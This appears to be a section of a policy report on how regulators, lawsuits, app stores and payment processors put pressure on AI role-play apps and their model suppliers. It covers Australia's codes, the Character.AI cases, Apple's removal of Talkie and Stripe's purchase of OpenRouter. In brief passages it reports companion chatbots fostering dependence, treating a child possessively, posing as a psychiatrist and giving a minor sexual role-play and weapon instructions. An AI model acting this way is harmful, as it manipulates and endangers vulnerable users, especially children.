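Australia's codes apply to one of the main role-play apps on OpenRouter. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, questioned Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI about their safeguards. It found that none had meaningful age checks, according to Biometric Update's *Companion chatbots not doing enough to protect kids*. Chub AI and Nomi had no dedicated moderation staff and did not report child sexual exploitation material to the authorities.

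These answers concern the apps' own safeguards, so they do not show what the apps' model suppliers did. A supplier could have blocked or reported some of the same material. But a supplier would have been unwise to assume that Chub AI was already blocking or reporting it.

Companies that break the codes face fines of up to A$49.5 million. A week before the deadline, Reuters reviewed the 50 most popular text-based AI products. Nine had introduced or announced age checks, and another 11 had blanket filters or planned to block Australian users. The other 30 had taken no apparent steps to comply, according to iTnews' *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines*.

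If an app ignores the codes, eSafety says it may act against "gatekeeper services" such as search engines and app stores, which help people find the app. Its examples don't include the providers that supply the app's models.

The Digital Duty of Care Bill would go further. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports that the amendment on chatbots would require online services to protect children from chatbots designed to encourage emotional dependence, but would not ban children from using chatbots. *AI Emotional Dependence Ban for Kids Passes in Australia* (Mills, 2026) puts the maximum penalty at A$109.2 million and argues that the bill makes AI developers liable for how they design their products. That may be true of a developer with its own companion app, but it is less clear that a company selling only API access would count as the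 online service responsible for a customer's character.

### Character.AI and the liability of suppliers

No court ruling or settlement appears to have made a provider liable merely for selling tokens to an independent role-play app. The lawsuits against Character.AI show how expensive such cases can be, but Character.AI sold its own app and was not an API customer like those described earlier.

Several families sued Character.AI after their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves. One of the teenagers, Sewell Setzer III, died in 2024 at age 14 after forming an obsessive attachment to one of the app's characters. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of these lawsuits in early 2026, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. dpa-AFX's *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026) reports five settled cases.

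Google's part in the settlements is the closest example of a lawsuit reaching a company behind the app. But Google had an unusually close connection to Character.AI, having hired its founders as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal, according to PYMNTS's *Character AI Files for Bankruptcy and Signs $20 Million Disney Deal* (2026). A host that sells an app $27,000 worth of tokens a month has a much weaker connection. The settlements also don't establish that either company was legally responsible.

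State governments brought cases too. Kentucky alleged that Character.AI's chatbots "preyed on children", and Pennsylvania sued over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. ČT24, the Czech public broadcaster's news channel, reports that New York's attorney general said an account registered to a 14-year-old had obtained sexual role-play and instructions for making weapons.

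On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. It listed assets and liabilities of $50 million to $100 million each, according to CNA's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (2026). Investors had once valued it at $1 billion. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, and Character.AI said it would wind down the platform if it found no buyer willing to run it.

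It is unclear how much of this decline resulted from child-safety cases. Character.AI blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" together. It had also lost its founders to Google and, in November 2025, had stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. That restriction may have protected children while reducing the app's audience, so any loss of users it caused could be seen as a result of fixing the problem as well as of the lawsuits.

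Meta's losses are larger and easier to attribute to child safety. In August 2026 a court ordered it to pay $567 million towards reducing harm to young users in New Mexico, on top of the $375 million in penalties from March. Meta has challenged both rulings. According to Singh, a separate agreement with 52 US state and territorial attorneys general could cost it up to $18.59 billion. These cases concern Meta's own platforms, not the companies that supply them.

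A provider could have to pay lawyers to defend a case even if it were never found liable. A customer's promise to cover those costs would be worth least if the customer went bankrupt.

### How pressure on an app can reach its provider

A law that applies only to the app can still affect the provider's income. If a regulator or an app store closes the app, the provider may lose all its income from that customer.

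Suppose a provider makes a monthly profit of M from an app and there is a chance h each month that outside pressure will close it. If M and h stay the same, the provider can expect a total future profit of

M ÷ h.

A filter that removes a share s of the app's traffic but lowers the chance of closure to k gives the provider

M(1 − s) ÷ k.

Ignoring its running cost, the filter is therefore worthwhile for the provider if k is less than h(1 − s). In the earlier example, an app the size of Janitor AI earned its provider $324,000 in monthly profit, and adult content made up 15.4 percent of role-play. With a 10 percent monthly chance of closure, the provider could expect $3.2 million in total profit. If a filter lowered that chance to 2 percent, it could expect $13.7 million, despite selling fewer tokens each month.

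Even a filter that lowered the monthly chance of closure from 10 percent to just under 8.5 percent would pay for itself. The 10 and 2 percent figures are invented, but the example shows how a provider could benefit from protecting a valuable app from its own users' violations.

This reasoning works best when the app depends on one provider. If users can choose among 20 hosts, a filter at one of them will do little to protect the app from closure. User-supplied keys further weaken the provider's incentive to filter, because users can take the same key to another app. If 70 percent of them did so when the original app closed, the provider would lose only 30 percent of the app's traffic.

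### Apple's removal of Talkie

Apple's removal of MiniMax's companion app Talkie shows that an app store can withdraw an app, and how users can get around the removal. Australia's ABC News and the UK-based Bureau of Investigative Journalism investigated the app together and gave Apple their evidence before the Bureau published its findings on 24 November 2026. *Apple Pulls MiniMax' Talkie App From App Store* (Kasanmascheff) reports that the version for Apple devices, Talkie Lab, had disappeared from the App Store worldwide by then.

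One case in the investigation involved a 12-year-old girl in Brisbane. On New Year's Eve in 2024, her mother found messages in which a Talkie character had insulted the girl. When the girl told the character she was crying, it apologised and then became possessive. She had first used Talkie on a friend's phone and later on computers at home and school. She still found ways to use it after her mother filtered the family's internet connection.

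Apple had already removed a separate Talkie app in December 2024 over objectionable material created by users. That gave Apple reason to watch the company's apps closely almost two years before the second removal. Mint's *What is Talkie?* reports that Apple cited sexual content in 2026 but did not say whether it involved minors.

Talkie had about 11 million monthly users across its app and website in October 2026, according to an estimate by the Chinese research firm Unique. In a survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, about 1 percent, or roughly 20 children, had ever used it. The Romanian article *Apple a retras o aplicație AI după o investigație despre copii* puts the number of Australian children who had used it at about 50,000. Any national estimate based on so few surveyed users would be imprecise.

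The investigation also found that users of Talkie and its Chinese version spent an average of more than 70 minutes a day in the apps. MiniMax's engineers had noticed that people chatted longer when they felt a stable connection with a character, and its published instructions told characters to be "close, protective, and possessive". The behaviour that upset the girl in Brisbane may therefore have been roughly what MiniMax intended, although the instructions do not show that it meant characters to speak this way to children.

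After Apple's decision, Talkie was still available on Google Play, where its listing showed more than 50 million downloads. Google told ABC, however, that only verified adults could use the app in Australia. Talkie's website also remained available at first. By 27 November it had blocked visitors from Australia and the UK, and eSafety said it was investigating the company.

Apple has also tightened its rules for similar apps, which now need an age rating of at least 18+. Since 16 November, developers have had to declare romantic or sexual companion features when they submit an update, and every app needs a declaration by 12 January 2027. These rules depend on what the app does, whichever company supplies its model.

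Apple's removal of Talkie affected MiniMax directly because MiniMax owned both the app and the model. If Talkie had bought tokens from an independent provider, Apple could have removed the app without acting against that provider, and other role-play apps could have kept using the same model.

### Why web apps escape this control

Janitor AI runs in a browser and SillyTavern runs on users' own computers, so neither needs Apple's approval. Removing an app from the App Store also would not stop a user's API key from working elsewhere.

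Apple cannot block the payment when users buy tokens on a provider's own website. Search engines could hide a role-play site from people looking for it, as eSafety has suggested, but existing users could still enter its address.

App stores still give companion apps that depend on phone users a reason to ask suppliers for better filters, because those apps could lose a large part of their audience if they were removed. But Apple has no control over the enthusiasts who account for much of SillyTavern's traffic.

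### Payment companies' rules on adult content

Payment companies can affect websites as well as phone apps. A company that takes card payments usually relies on a processor such as Stripe, which must follow the requirements of its banks and of card networks such as Visa and Mastercard.

Stripe's *Prohibited and Restricted Businesses List* bars the sale of sexually explicit material designed for sexual gratification, including literature. Stripe attributes the restriction partly to its financial partners and partly to the risk to itself. 404 Media reported that Stripe extended the ban to AI-generated material in January 2024. A version of Stripe's rules from October 2026 also bars adult live-chat features, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026).

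As written, these rules are stricter than OpenAI's usage policy, so an app might have to restrict explicit stories that its model supplier allows or risk losing its payment service.

A processor's rules can also affect businesses that are not mainly about adult content. Kotaku reports that the crowdfunding site Kickstarter introduced restrictions on nudity and "implied sex acts", then withdrew them about a week later after complaints from creators. Kickstarter said Stripe's requirements were the main reason for the restrictions. An aggregator such as OpenRouter could face similar pressure over a small part of its traffic.

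Payment companies may enforce their own rules unevenly. 404 Media found that Stripe kept serving Mage and CivitAI, two sites linked to AI-generated pornography, even though it bans adult material. Like an AI provider, Stripe earns money from the customers it may have to cut off, but these cases do not show that it kept the sites for their revenue.

Broad restrictions can also lead to mistakes. During a dispute over the removal of adult games from online stores, some of Stripe's support staff told people that the company barred LGBTQ content. Stripe apologised and told Aftermath that the staff were wrong. A company that runs a role-play app might also ban more than the rules require if it feared losing its payment service.

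User-supplied keys help apps avoid payment rules too. When Janitor AI users buy tokens directly from a host, the payment is for general access to a model, and Janitor AI doesn't have to process it. The site's own Router is more exposed because subscribers pay Janitor AI for tokens. A processor that considered the site an adult business could cut off those payments without affecting people who bring their own keys.

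### Stripe's purchase of OpenRouter

Stripe completed its purchase of OpenRouter on 10 November 2026, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、AIモデル選択基盤「OpenRouter」の買収を完了、収益とコスト最適化を支援* (2026). Neither company disclosed the price. *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+* (Dina, 2026) cites reports of $7.5 billion and more than $8 billion, compared with a valuation of about $1.3 billion earlier in the year.

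Stripe's rules had not kept role-play off OpenRouter before Stripe bought the company. TecnoAndroid's *Stripe compra OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter was already using Stripe's invoicing, tax and fraud services in January 2026. Stripe may have considered OpenRouter a general software company, since it sells access to models rather than finished stories.

OpenRouter's size supports that view. IT之家's *全球最大 AI 聚合平台 OpenRouter 正式并入 Stripe* (2026) puts its October traffic at about 790 trillion tokens, about 76 percent of it from agents. If role-play stayed at its estimated May volume of 7.9 trillion tokens a month, it made up 1 percent of the total. At the 2025 rate, adult content would be about 0.15 percent of the total.

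Stripe's published rules have no exception for businesses that sell only a little adult content, although Stripe uses a 25 percent threshold in its marijuana guidance to decide where some marketing and software companies can operate. Stripe could therefore allow OpenRouter's explicit traffic only by either deciding that selling tokens is different from selling adult content or making an exception.

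Stripe has little financial reason to protect this traffic. At the prices estimated earlier, all role-play would earn OpenRouter about $3.8 million a year in fees, or 0.05 percent of the reported $7.5 billion purchase price. A dispute with a card network could threaten Stripe's payment business, which matters far more to it. OpenRouter had no such business to protect when it was independent.

So far there is no public sign of a ban. When OpenRouter announced the deal, it said its product and current commitments would stay the same. It also praised Stripe's work against fraud and abuse. Stripe's announcement focused on helping businesses control their token costs. Neither announcement mentioned adult content.

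Twelve days after announcing the sale, OpenRouter raised its minimum age to 18. Stripe may have influenced the change, but child-safety laws would also explain it, and the timing alone is weak evidence.

Stripe could restrict explicit role-play without banning every role-play app. For example, it could require large apps to explain their age checks, or it could bar OpenRouter from selling models that hosts advertise for adult content. Enforcing a ban within individual chats would be harder because OpenRouter does not log their text by default. OpenRouter would need either help from providers or its own software to check requests as they passed through.

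### Whether pressure just moves the traffic

Critics can argue that outside pressure drives people to less visible hosts with weaker safeguards. Some evidence supports this concern. The girl in Brisbane kept finding ways back to Talkie, and eSafety found that Chub AI and Nomi did not report child sexual exploitation material. If users leave a provider that reports such material for one that does not, the authorities may learn less about it.

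Whether pressure reduces harm depends on how many people switch to another service and how many harmful chats they have there. Suppose 60 percent of the affected users switch and each has 1.5 times as many harmful chats as before, while the rest stop having them. The total number of harmful chats would fall by 10 percent, because 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. If each person who switched had twice as many as before, the total would rise by 20 percent.

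Children are probably less likely than adult enthusiasts to move to an alternative. An enthusiast can install SillyTavern, buy credits and compare hosts in an afternoon, but a child may not have a payment card or know how an API key works. Making the easiest apps safer could therefore prevent many unsafe chats, even if determined adults can still go elsewhere.

Visible companies were also among the first to respond to Australia's codes. ChatGPT, Claude and Replika had started introducing age checks or blanket filters before the deadline, according to iTnews. HammerAI, a smaller service, planned to block Australian users. Those users might have moved to a less careful service or to one of the larger products with safeguards.

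Payment rules are harder to avoid by switching hosts, since a new host also has to charge its customers. These rules have much less effect on free services. Talkie makes money from advertisements, Janitor AI offers a free house model, and running a model on one's own computer requires no payment.
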